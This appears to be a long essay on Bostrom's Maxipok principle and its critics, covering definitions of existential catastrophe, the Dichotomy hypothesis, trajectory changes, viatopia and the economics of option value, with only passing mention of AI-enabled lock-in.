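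This matters to anyone who hopes that long deliberation will find something much better than people now expect. Suppose that humanity is heading for a future worth 30% of the best possible one, and a government then locks in a future worth 25%. The expected value has fallen by only a sixth, so on Greaves's definition there has been no existential catastrophe. Bostrom's concept of flawed realization compares the result with what was possible, and three quarters of that value has been lost. His definition gives people more reason to keep looking for something better.

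Greaves calls finding it an existential eucatastrophe, a name suggested by Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt. This is an event that at least roughly doubles expected value, such as a rise from 30% to 90% in the same example. If such a discovery was always very unlikely, failing to make it would hardly change expected value. The failure would therefore not be a catastrophe on Greaves's definition, and Maxipok would give people no reason to seek the discovery.

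Her definition also fits awkwardly with Maxipok when a regime unexpectedly falls. Greaves suggests describing this as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. Bostrom's OK outcome has to avoid existential catastrophe, so a history that recovered and flourished for a billion years would not count as OK because of one bad century. Maxipok makes more sense if we judge each possible history by how it turns out, which is close to an alternative Greaves allows. On that view, the takeover would have a 99% chance of leading to a catastrophe.

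People may also be unable to tell whether a loss is permanent. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it, which is reasonable given what they know. The catastrophe happens when the regime takes over, even if people only find out later. Values could become permanent in the same way if people put off a decision, wrongly believing they could still make it later.

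Greaves discusses permanence using a case she admits is unrealistic. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims outnumber the people expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life returns to normal after the sadist dies. The loss in expected value could be as large as that from extinction. She sees a reason to exclude such cases by requiring the loss to be permanent, since the catastrophes people actually worry about lower the value of the whole future. Bostrom's definition already has that requirement. A history that included the torture could therefore be an OK outcome, in which case Maxipok would give no reason to prefer the same history without the torture.

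## Is an OK outcome enough?

Maxipok sorts futures only into OK and not OK, so an action that moved humanity from 70% of the possible value to all of it would not count as an improvement. This is harmless if nearly all surviving civilizations would do about equally well, or if nobody alive today can influence how well ours does. Otherwise, people who follow the rule may neglect the quality of the future or even reduce it.

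### Small changes that last

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) agreed with Bostrom that our effect on the far future matters most, but not that reducing existential risk must be the best way to improve it.

A good deed, such as curing a child's blindness, can bring ordinary benefits. It can also speed up development, for example if the child later helps the economy grow slightly faster. Finally, it can have a lasting effect on how the future unfolds, which Beckstead called a trajectory change. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. Later writers usually use the term only for lasting changes in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens, and it has that narrower meaning below.

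If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so a little later, so he mostly made electric light arrive sooner. The US Constitution is different, because the particular men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and Americans have found it hard to amend. Future people may not fix what their ancestors got wrong. If their values have changed too, they may not see a problem, and an entrenched convention may be too hard to replace.

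Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with speeding up development and providing ordinary benefits, but not with making other lasting changes. Beckstead accepted that extinction is a far bigger problem than a flaw in social norms that makes the future one millionth worse. But he argued that the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where to work, since some problems are much easier to solve than others. A project with a 1 in 10 chance of correcting the norm would have ten times the expected value of one with a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction.

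Beckstead therefore concluded that people should judge actions by all their expected effects on humanity's trajectory. He thought this favoured broad efforts, such as better education, science and political systems, because nobody can predict most trajectory changes in detail. For example, no one could have foreseen the lasting effects of Jesus's life. He admitted that estimates of how ordinary good works shape the far future are very speculative, which seriously weakens the case for broad efforts.

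In an e-mail that Beckstead printed under his post, Bostrom replied that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be correct, but that a principle weakened to "do what is best" is sterile. He also pointed out that Maxipok already covers permanent lock-in to a radically inferior state, and that people can follow it indirectly, for example by improving education, as well as through direct methods such as asteroid defence.

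He conceded more on the central question, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two. He gave two reasons to expect futures of the first kind: extinction is fairly all-or-nothing, and "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would get ever closer to the best course.

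Beckstead agreed that this was the key question, but thought Bostrom's argument alone could justify putting existential risk first only if we had high confidence in convergence. He later restated his view in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, writing that if humanity survives, its trajectory should be as good as possible.

### Splitting an action's impact in two

William MacAskill and his co-author Assadi took up Bostrom's remark in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value is

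ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

P_x is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they take it and humanity avoids catastrophe. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline.

The term (P_x − P_b) × K_b is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term P_x × (K_x − K_b) is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

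The formula's derivation counts catastrophe as having zero value. The expected value of the future is then P × K, so the gain is P_x × K_x − P_b × K_b, and adding and subtracting P_x × K_b gives the two terms. This assumption hides the differences between catastrophes. An action that replaced a future full of torture with a painless extinction would have no impact under this formula, though it would matter a great deal.

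The expected value is the product of P, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K, the average value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. A 1% proportional rise in either is therefore worth the same. If P is already 90%, it can rise by at most a ninth. If surviving civilizations would on average achieve only a fifth of the possible value, K could in principle rise fivefold.

MacAskill and Assadi use their Strong World Government case to show that following Maxipok can do harm. In the scenario, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at every future time.

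If the future without the government is worth 1, then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1, K_b is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05), or −0.05. The government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04, but a 5% loss is not drastic, so it is still the better choice under Maxipok. The government would raise the expected value if the risk of extinction were above 5%, or if the lasting loss were below 1%.

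The result changes if the government would usually cause no lasting loss but had a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny that destroyed nearly all the future's value.

| Choice | Chance of an OK outcome | Value of an OK outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| Government with a certain 5% loss | 100% | 95 | 95 |
| Government with a 5% chance of a worthless tyranny | 95% | 100 | 95 |

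Both governments have the same expected value, but under Maxipok we should choose the one with the certain loss over the one that might become a tyranny. The rule works well for risks of losing everything but can fail when a small loss is certain.

### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that would justify Maxipok "Dichotomy". Under this assumption, possible futures cluster strongly around two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, and nothing we do can move the future outside those clusters.

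They also make Maxipok more precise. In their version, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

Dichotomy supports this version if we add two assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi do not dispute. The first is that people can make a real difference to the chance of catastrophe. The second is that differences in value within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. Trajectory impact is then always tiny, because we can gain much only by moving probability from the low cluster to the high one.

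A permanent world dictator seems an obvious counterexample to Dichotomy. The value of his regime could lie anywhere on the scale, depending on what he wanted. Defenders of Dichotomy need a reason to think that intermediate cases are rare.

### Do good civilizations converge?

MacAskill and Assadi read Bostrom as suggesting that any civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will end up achieving perhaps 90%. They compare this to gravity, where an object passing a planet is either captured or escapes, depending on how close it comes, and does not stay suspended in between.

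The dictator is the hardest case for this idea. He has no rivals whose competition would push his society towards any particular form. He might learn what is good and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he might make sure he never heard them.

A better argument for convergence starts from wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral causes. Each extra unit she spends on herself adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each unit she spends on moral causes adds about the same amount. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. For example, if f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is 0.001 × y, she will spend her first 1,000 units on herself and everything beyond that on moral causes. With 10,000 units, she gives away 90%, and with a million, 99.9%. A vastly richer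 civilization might therefore devote almost everything to the good, even if its members cared about it only slightly.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish wishes don't level off either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. If many people each want to be the richest, they can compete without limit, although each would stop if she were far enough ahead. People may also use the resources they set aside for moral ends on a mistaken morality. For example, a civilization could fill the universe with temples to its favoured god.

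One reader of *Against Maxipok*, the EA Forum version of the paper, defended convergence in a different way. If some people want to help chickens and others want to help cows, sharing information may not settle their disagreement. But people who want to do whatever is right, without a fixed view of what that is, have a reason to learn from each other. The reader argued that once they pooled what they knew, they would roughly agree on how probable each moral theory is, and so would aim at similar futures.

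This is a reasonable argument that people would come to agree, though the mathematical results behind it require them to start from shared assumptions. It's a weaker argument that the outcome would be good, because people who agree can still be wrong. Maxipok would still hold if they were wrong, because if every surviving civilization ended up at the same mediocre future whatever we did, we could influence only whether we survived.

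### Does value have a ceiling?

A near-best future might also be common because it is easy to achieve. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society they call Common-sense Utopia. It has a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, with little suffering and no war. By ordinary moral judgement, this society has a large part of the value of the best possible future. MacAskill and Assadi think no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, would be better than a guarantee of this utopia.

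One way to express that judgement is to add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a curve that rises ever more slowly towards a limit, such as the function tanh, whose limit is 1. If we choose units in which Common-sense Utopia has a total wellbeing of 2, its value is tanh(2), or 0.96. A civilization ten times as large would have a value just under 1, and one a hundredth of the size would have a value of 0.02. Most large, happy futures would be close to the limit, and extinction would be far below it. The limit also prevents a tiny chance of an enormous amount of wellbeing from outweighing everything else.

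If the ceiling is too high, surviving civilizations will again vary widely in value, but if it is so low that the present world has nearly reached it, survival will add little and the argument for attending to the far future will fail.

The sum also includes everyone who has ever lived anywhere. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that the wellbeing of ancient societies or distant aliens should affect what we ought to do today. Including them all would also undermine Dichotomy. If humanity's whole future were a millionth of the total, it would cover a piece of the curve so short as to be almost straight. Doubling the size of a happy future would then almost double its value, as it does without a ceiling.

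Their strongest objection concerns bad futures. Suppose the solar system is about to contain a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering. A new technology would painlessly end everything with probability p, and would otherwise multiply the number of victims by ten. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if p is above 90%. (MacAskill and Assadi print the condition as p < 0.1, but it should be 1 − p < 0.1.) Many people would find this answer plausible, and there seems to be no amount of suffering beyond which more stops mattering.

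There may be a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad. If so, Dichotomy fails, because terrible futures could range from slightly to immensely bad, and making one less bad would be valuable. The case for survival also becomes doubtful. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If Common-sense Utopia is close to the limit of goodness, a future that devoted all of them to suffering would be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of such a future would make human survival bad in expectation, which would be a separate reason to reject Maxipok.

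A forum reader replied that vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely because people who preferred death could choose it, though suffering created as a threat might be an exception. But farm animals can't make that choice, and future digital minds might not be able to either. The reader would also have to be almost certain that those lives won't exist, because the ceiling makes even a tiny probability of them decisive.

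### Are the best uses far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true without convergence or a ceiling, if the best way of using resources were vastly better than any other likely way. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothesis the extremity of the best. They call the most valuable thing a civilization could make from a unit of resources "valorium". If classical hedonism is right, and only pleasure is good, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. Under the hypothesis, a civilization would achieve nearly all the possible value if it filled the universe with valorium, and almost none otherwise.

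The precise version of the hypothesis compares two averages across the ways future civilizations are likely to use resources. The first covers uses at least 90% as efficient as the best. The second covers uses that have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. The hypothesis is true if the second average is less than a thousandth of the first.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that we can infer little about which arrangements of matter people will choose from the fact that almost all possible arrangements are worthless. General Motors makes working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

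The evidence from human experience is mixed:

- Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky made a similar claim about moments before an epileptic seizure.
- In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is a striking gap, although it would take ten successive doublings to reach a factor of a thousand.
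- The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so that each doubling adds about the same amount, and pleasure may behave similarly. This suggests fewer extremes. But it may hold only within one kind of experience, and holding a newborn child could still be many times better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also propose a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years that feel as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives you a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience physically possible, and otherwise ten neutral years. If the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than your best moments, the gamble has the higher expected value. Most people would probably take the guaranteed ten years. But nobody can easily imagine an experience a thousand times better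 than any they have had, so their choice is weak evidence.

MacAskill and Assadi add that evolution may have made human pleasure unusually limited. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in minutes but can gain nothing comparable in that time, so natural selection favors pain that is more intense than joy. Other minds could feel much more intense pleasure. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, and the question is harder still on theories that value things other than pleasure. It is not clear how anyone would find out whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset.

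### Dividing the universe

Even if only valorium matters, different groups may settle different parts of space. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the future could then contain anything from almost none to all of the possible value, depending on how much the valorium makers control. Individuals might also split their budgets between good and worthless things.

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival and, if it survives, groups with the right values would control 30% of the resources. Raising their share to 31% would gain 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009 of the possible value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. The change in shares would be worth three times as much, even though the difference between 30% and 31% is not a catastrophe.

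A forum reader objected that this works only with a few groups. If a vast number of groups settled space, their successes and failures would average out, and the total would be hard to influence. Averaging would indeed make the total predictable. With 1,000 independent groups, each with a 50% chance of good values, the share with good values would nearly always be between 45% and 55%. But if people could raise every group's chance from 50% to 51% before the groups separated, the expected share would still rise by one percentage point. The total can therefore be influenced if an early choice reaches many groups at once, as a widely shared constitution or moral tradition might.

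Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the people who suggested the term "eucatastrophe", writes in *Beyond Maxipok* that trade between groups might also reduce the number of intermediate outcomes. He assigns little probability to worlds divided between groups.

### Being unsure about Dichotomy

Someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over the possibilities. If one distribution of futures has two sharp peaks and another is spread out, the average has some probability in the middle. In Strong World Government, suppose there is a probability c that later generations would end the authoritarian controls early and converge on the best path, avoiding the 5% loss. The expected loss is then 5% × (1 − c), which is less than the one-point gain in safety only if c is above 80%. Someone 70% confident in convergence should still reject the government.

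This simple averaging could mislead if the best futures were much better on the theories that support Dichotomy, because those theories would then dominate the calculation, much as the total view dominated the person-affecting view. MacAskill and Assadi consider five ways of putting different theories of value on one scale, such as assuming that all theories agree on the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, or on how bad it is to stub a toe. None of the five makes the best futures better on a theory with a ceiling. Two of them, including the one based on stubbing a toe, do make the best futures better if the extremity of the best is true.

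But this kind of reasoning soon gives extreme results. Suppose you give 90% probability to a theory on which the best use of resources is 10 times as good as the typical one, 9% to a theory on which it is 1,000 times as good, and 1% to a theory on which it is 100,000 times as good. The theories contribute 9, 90 and 1,000 to the expected value, so the least likely one matters most. Adding still more extreme theories makes the expected value grow without limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to theories with enormous upsides.

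Even if morality is objective and surviving societies discover it, they could ignore it. Nor does it follow that little is at stake if morality isn't objective. A forum reader added that many philosophers who deny objective moral facts still hold that helping the poor would be right whatever anyone's attitudes were, so for them the stakes are just as high.

### Do other effects wash out?

Maxipok might be right even if Dichotomy is false. Perhaps only extinction has lasting effects, and the effects of every dictatorship, war and cultural revolution will eventually fade.

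MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule than Maxipok, namely maximizing the chance that some civilization descended from humanity survives. If a superintelligent AI killed everyone and built a lasting civilization of its own, that civilization would still descend from humanity. So the narrower rule would give no reason to work on making such AI safe, which Ord had listed as the highest priority.

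They also think that some effects will last, and that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Their main mechanism is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of work. A government could order such a system to enforce a constitution. Unlike a human official, the system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places, and check itself against them for changes in its goals. Space settlement is another mechanism. The enormous distances between stars suggest that a group holding a star system could defend it against much stronger attackers, so whoever gets there first may keep it.

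A brief event can lead to lasting control through these mechanisms. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for ten years and uses them to find ways to stay in power for another twenty. If AGI arrives in that time, he can make his rule permanent.

A forum reader doubted that AGI would preserve its values so well. The system would keep gathering evidence, which might gradually change the meaning of the concepts that define its goals. Rational agents also sometimes choose at random, which could eventually let people escape. The objection is strong because the regime would have to last so long. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a chance of falling below about 1 in 14 million per century, and few people could be confident that any institution is that stable.

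But the regime's fall would not undo everything. By then it might have divided up the galaxies, permanently destroyed cultures, or decided which minds existed to replace it. What followed would also probably be different than if the regime had never existed. The objection is therefore a better reason to think that specific institutions will end than that their effects will disappear.

### Replies on behalf of Maxipok

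Owen Cotton-Barratt made the most substantial published replies, in comments under the forum version. He objected to calling Maxipok false, because Bostrom had claimed only that it was a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can only be more or less useful than its rivals. In his view, MacAskill and Assadi had refuted only "strong maxipok", the claim that almost everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt the rule as a guiding principle.

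He also thought that they had set Maxipok's defenders too hard a task, because the strong version of the rule needs an implausibly strong Dichotomy. He found a weaker one more attractive. It holds that most things that could become locked in, and would move humanity away from the best outcomes, would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible and so would themselves be existential catastrophes.

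Suppose ten mistakes are equally likely to become permanent, and that nine of them would each cost 95% of the future's value while one would cost 5%. The nine account for over 99% of the expected loss, so someone who followed Maxipok would miss very little. Working on the small one would do more good only if the same effort reduced its probability by more than 19 times as much. Such opportunities may exist, as Beckstead's argument suggests, but a counterexample like Strong World Government doesn't show that they are common.

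Cotton-Barratt also wanted practical guidance for finding better actions before giving up a useful rule. MacAskill and Assadi had suggested some, but hadn't argued that people who followed it would do more good than people who followed Maxipok. His complaint has some merit. They propose replacing Maxipok with work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Strong World Government qualifies, with a change of about 4%. But applying the test requires judging the value of entire futures, whereas people can often tell what would reduce the risk of a pandemic.

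Another forum reader argued that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for deciding. People who abandon Maxipok may be tempted to impose their preferred future on everyone else.

### When values can wait

If surviving societies converge on the good from almost any starting point, people today can safely leave questions of value to their descendants. They should concentrate on survival and not rush anything else. Someone who held the extreme form of this view, that even a dictator would come to accept the right values, would see little need for a deliberate pause.

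Bostrom's remark was more modest because it covered only civilizations that are already good enough. Someone who accepts it can still leave the answers for later, but has to make sure that a good enough civilization inherits the future. The main danger would be a lock-in before convergence. Waiting is then useful because it protects a process that people expect to succeed.

If there is no general tendency to converge, how people settle their values becomes worth influencing in its own right. MacAskill and Assadi suggest changing when irreversible decisions happen. Governments could agree to slow the development of AGI, temporarily ban settling space or acquiring resources there, or write treaties that lapse unless renewed. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest improving the decisions, for instance by spreading power over AGI among several countries and companies, or by encouraging wide moral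 discussion before anything becomes permanent. A pause would still be valuable on this view, but its rules might matter as much as its length. Who takes part, and what each group controls when the pause ends, would help decide the result, though whether later people would choose well is a separate question.

*Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, from Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Assadi's paper, offers a reason to work on people's values before survival is more secure. Its rule of thumb is that when several factors multiply together, people who work on one should act as if they were optimistic about the others. Suppose you think humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Nine tenths of the expected benefit of improving people's values then comes from the 90% case, so you should plan mainly for that case.

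The same work, which builds on an idea of Cotton-Barratt's and a formal model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato, also gives the rule that, other things being equal, it is better to work on problems whose difficulty you know. This counts somewhat against work on values. Extra effort is wasted if nearly every surviving society will find the good or if almost none can, so someone who thinks that both extremes are likely should expect her effort to matter only in the cases in between.

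### Aims that might replace Maxipok

In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt proposes good reflective governance as an aim alongside Maxipok. He roughly accepts a dichotomous picture of the future, but thinks something must cause convergence on great futures. A civilization must get many decisions right to reach a great future, and is very unlikely to do so by luck. With 20 such decisions and an even chance of getting each one right, it would get them all right about once in a million tries. If its process got each one right 99% of the time, it would get them all right 82% of the time. Great futures should therefore almost always come from a process that makes systematically good decisions.

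A civilization with a good enough process of this kind would try to pass on one at least as good, so the condition would tend to persist, as extinction does. Cotton-Barratt concludes that people have two sensible targets, avoiding existential catastrophe and reaching good reflective governance. He avoids the term "long reflection" because the reflection may never end, as people may keep working on new questions far into the future.

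Cotton-Barratt does not think anyone should try to set up the final process soon. He thinks ordinary planning works for less than about twenty years and meaningful prediction for perhaps a thousand, or much less if technology accelerates. He places good reflective governance between those limits. In the meantime, people can encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity. But a thoughtful dictatorship could reflect carefully for ever on the wrong foundations. He worries more about leaving out a crucial ingredient than about including too many, since good reflection can discard what turns out not to matter.

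His aim is closer to Maxipok than it first appears. On Bostrom's definition, a civilization that reflects but achieves only a small part of the possible value has suffered a flawed realization, so making good reflective governance more likely also makes an OK outcome more likely. His aim adds a practical focus on civilizations that are in no immediate danger but have no reliable way of working out what future to pursue.

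MacAskill makes a broader proposal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia as a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb towards before they know their destination. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but he thinks there could be others. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society and has a bad record, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

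MacAskill describes viatopia using John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to prevent war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as open options, people willing to reflect on their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

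Bostrom suggested something similar in his 2013 e-mail. He described a civilization that people could trust to resolve moral uncertainty where possible and to find acceptable compromises where it isn't, and he thought people with different views might agree to work towards it. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* groups good reflective governance and the long reflection with coherent extrapolated volition, the idea of having an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

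People can agree on these aims more easily than on a particular utopia, but the aims aren't neutral. Wealth and technology would also help a bad regime entrench itself. MacAskill's provisional list includes both keeping a wide range of futures possible and making viatopian structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These two aims can conflict, since a structure that nobody can overturn is itself a lock-in.

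## Keeping options open while values are uncertain

A structure that nobody can overturn is dangerous mainly because its builders may be wrong about what it should protect. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom considered how people should act if they suspect they are wrong in this way. In his story of the reliable genie, humanity could agree on a wish, face no technical danger, and still ruin its future by choosing badly. He argued that people who might choose badly should avoid irrevocable choices for now and become better at choosing.

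### Uncertainty about values as a risk

An empty cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Bostrom uses this example for uncertainty about facts, then makes a parallel argument about values. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant consequences for people or any other creature that matters morally. If you are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would not be good, you have a reason to prefer that the event not happen. For example, if you think there is a 20% chance that the loss is worth −50 on some scale and an 80% chance that it is worth nothing, its expected value is −10.

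The example is easy because the loss can't be good, which is rarely true of large decisions about the future. Someone might think that redesigning human nature has a 20% chance of being worth −50 and a 20% chance of being worth +50. The expected value is then zero, and neither going ahead nor refusing forever is obviously the cautious choice. Bostrom says that people should clearly take moral uncertainty into account, but that exactly how to do so is an open question.

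Bostrom's argument about option value deals with these harder cases. He thought people may not yet be able even to imagine the best ends for humanity. If so, the best way to make a valuable future more likely is plausibly to ensure that there will be a later humanity with great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely". Any existential catastrophe would prevent that, so this is another argument for Maxipok.

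This argument does not require total utilitarianism, which Bostrom's calculations in the same paper assume. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who would base ethics in this area on a commitment to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes the search for philosophical understanding. Other people might feel a duty to hand on what their ancestors left them, or think that policy should follow whatever most people would support after reasonable deliberation. Bostrom thinks all these outlooks favour preventing existential catastrophe, though they differ over how much priority it deserves. Someone unsure which outlook is right can therefore work to prevent existential catastrophe now and consider their remaining disagreements later.

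### The four conditions

Survival alone would not make people choose well. Bostrom lists four things that humanity should also acquire or keep. The last column of the table describes what could go wrong if people lacked one of them but had the other three.

| Condition | What it contributes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insight: greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement | People can predict what each option would lead to and what it would be worth | A united and powerful humanity sincerely chooses a bad future |
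| Coordination: a greater ability to solve global problems together | People have more options | Everyone knows what to do, but rivalry prevents it |
| Capability: better technology and more resources | People have more options | People know what is good and can't bring it about |
| Uncorrupted values | People want to choose well | People understand what is good and don't care |

All four conditions are necessary, so being strong in three does not make up for failing in the fourth. If each independently had a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 66%. If three were certain and the fourth had a 10% chance, the overall chance would be 10%.

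Bostrom wants people to reach this state with their values uncorrupted, and improved if possible. This condition is the hardest to apply, because corruption and improvement can look alike to people who hold the old values. If Kant had learned that later Europeans would let women vote and reject his ranking of the races, he might well have thought their morals had decayed. A society that judges its descendants by its own standards will count every correction of its moral mistakes as a loss. But if it accepts whatever they come to believe, it has no defence against a regime that produces agreement with drugs or propaganda.

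It may be better to judge how values change than where they end up. A change brought about by new evidence, or by listening to previously silenced people, is more plausibly an improvement than one caused by manipulation or by competition that rewards ruthlessness. Bostrom does not offer this test, and it would not settle every case, because a skilled arguer can persuade people of something false without deceiving them about any fact.

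He does mention some ways to improve society's ability to recognize important truths and act on them, including new teaching methods, online tools for collaboration, progress in philosophy, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He expected such improvements to direct more money to preventing existential catastrophe, but they would also help meet the first condition. People could also drop most of them easily if they disappointed, which is useful for anyone trying not to commit to anything yet. Biological enhancement of human thinking, which is also on his list, may be harder to reverse.

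In the footnote where he calls for continued philosophical deliberation, Bostrom first writes that humanity would ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case long and careful collective deliberation showed that a quick end would be better than continuing. He considers that outcome fairly unlikely, and adds that the ability might be beneficial only if people had first become wise enough not to use it by mistake.

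A simple calculation supports the warning, showing that an extra option helps only if people are likely to use it well. Suppose the future has a 95% chance of being worth 100 and a 5% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 90. If people could recognize the bad case and end it, for a value of 0, the expected value would rise to 95. But if there were also more than about a 5% chance that they would end a good future by mistake, they would be better off without the option.

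The other half of Bostrom's advice, to avoid irrevocable mistakes in the meantime, also needs interpretation. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. In that sense, Bostrom's advice would forbid everything, including waiting, since nobody can recover the lives or starlight lost during a delay. Environmental ethics and environmental economics each use a narrower meaning. In the first, some losses are irreversible because they are distinctive in kind. In the second, an irreversible step gives up flexibility that would have been useful later. Bostrom's concern is closer to the economists'.

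### Option value before Bostrom

Economists worked out this idea while studying wilderness. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop land when nobody yet knows how much preserving it would be worth. Development can't be undone, so preserving the land for now keeps both options open. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

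Suppose a dam in a valley would bring a net benefit of 100. The valley is worth 200 if one of its plants turns out to yield a medicine, which has a 30% chance, and 40 otherwise. Its expected value is 88, so a simple comparison favours the dam. But suppose waiting ten years would reveal whether the plant is useful and reduce the benefit of the dam to 90. Waiting then gives a 30% chance of keeping a valley worth 200 and a 70% chance of building a dam worth 90, for an expected value of 123. The government should wait, even though the dam is worth more than the valley on present knowledge.

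If the government waited ten years without learning anything, it would build the dam and get 90. Economists call the difference of 33 between this and 123 the quasi-option value. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The prefix "quasi" distinguishes it from an older idea of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk, whereas Arrow and Fisher's result holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

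The value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility, and a chance to learn. If the government already knew what the plant was worth, it would have no reason to wait. If it could restore the valley cheaply, it could build at once and correct any mistake. And if it would learn nothing in ten years, waiting would only reduce the benefit of the dam.

Spending can also be irreversible. The OECD text mentions fishing fleets, because specialised boats are hard to convert to other uses. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment, and Fisher (1997) examined how the two theories are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

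In their 1974 work, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value*. Within that framework, he wrote, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponing development. But some knowledge comes only from doing. People could not have learned much about how democracies behave just by thinking about them while leaving every monarchy in place. If moral knowledge is partly like this, a society that tries nothing new while it deliberates about its values may learn little, and it would do better to run many small experiments that it can abandon.

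The closest economic parallel to Bostrom's argument is *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), a report on valuing things such as biodiversity when people's future preferences are uncertain. This uncertainty can be a strong reason for conservation, and under certain conditions it has the same effect as a lower discount rate on future benefits. But the economists were uncertain about what later people will want, while Bostrom was uncertain about what is good. If later generations stop caring about forests, the forests will have turned out to be worth less on the economists' approach, whereas on Bostrom's the indifference might be a sign that those generations' values have become corrupt.

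Lawyers and philosophers were meanwhile applying similar ideas to future generations. Edith Brown Weiss, an American professor of international and environmental law, argued that people today should not try to guess what later generations will need. *Valuing the Environment* repeats her example of natural gas that contains helium. People may burn a resource before anyone discovers its best use, and developing a substitute may cost more than conserving it would have. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) lists the three principles of fairness between generations that she proposed in 1989: conservation of options, quality and access.

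Brown Weiss's principle differs from simple preservation. In the preservationist model described in United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, people save resources and leave nothing significantly altered. An old rule of English water law was similar, letting people use a stream only if they did not impair its quantity or quality for others. Bostrom is much further from preservationism than Brown Weiss. He would keep open the option of changing almost everything, wants humanity to have far more technology, and thinks that some changes to human nature might be very desirable.

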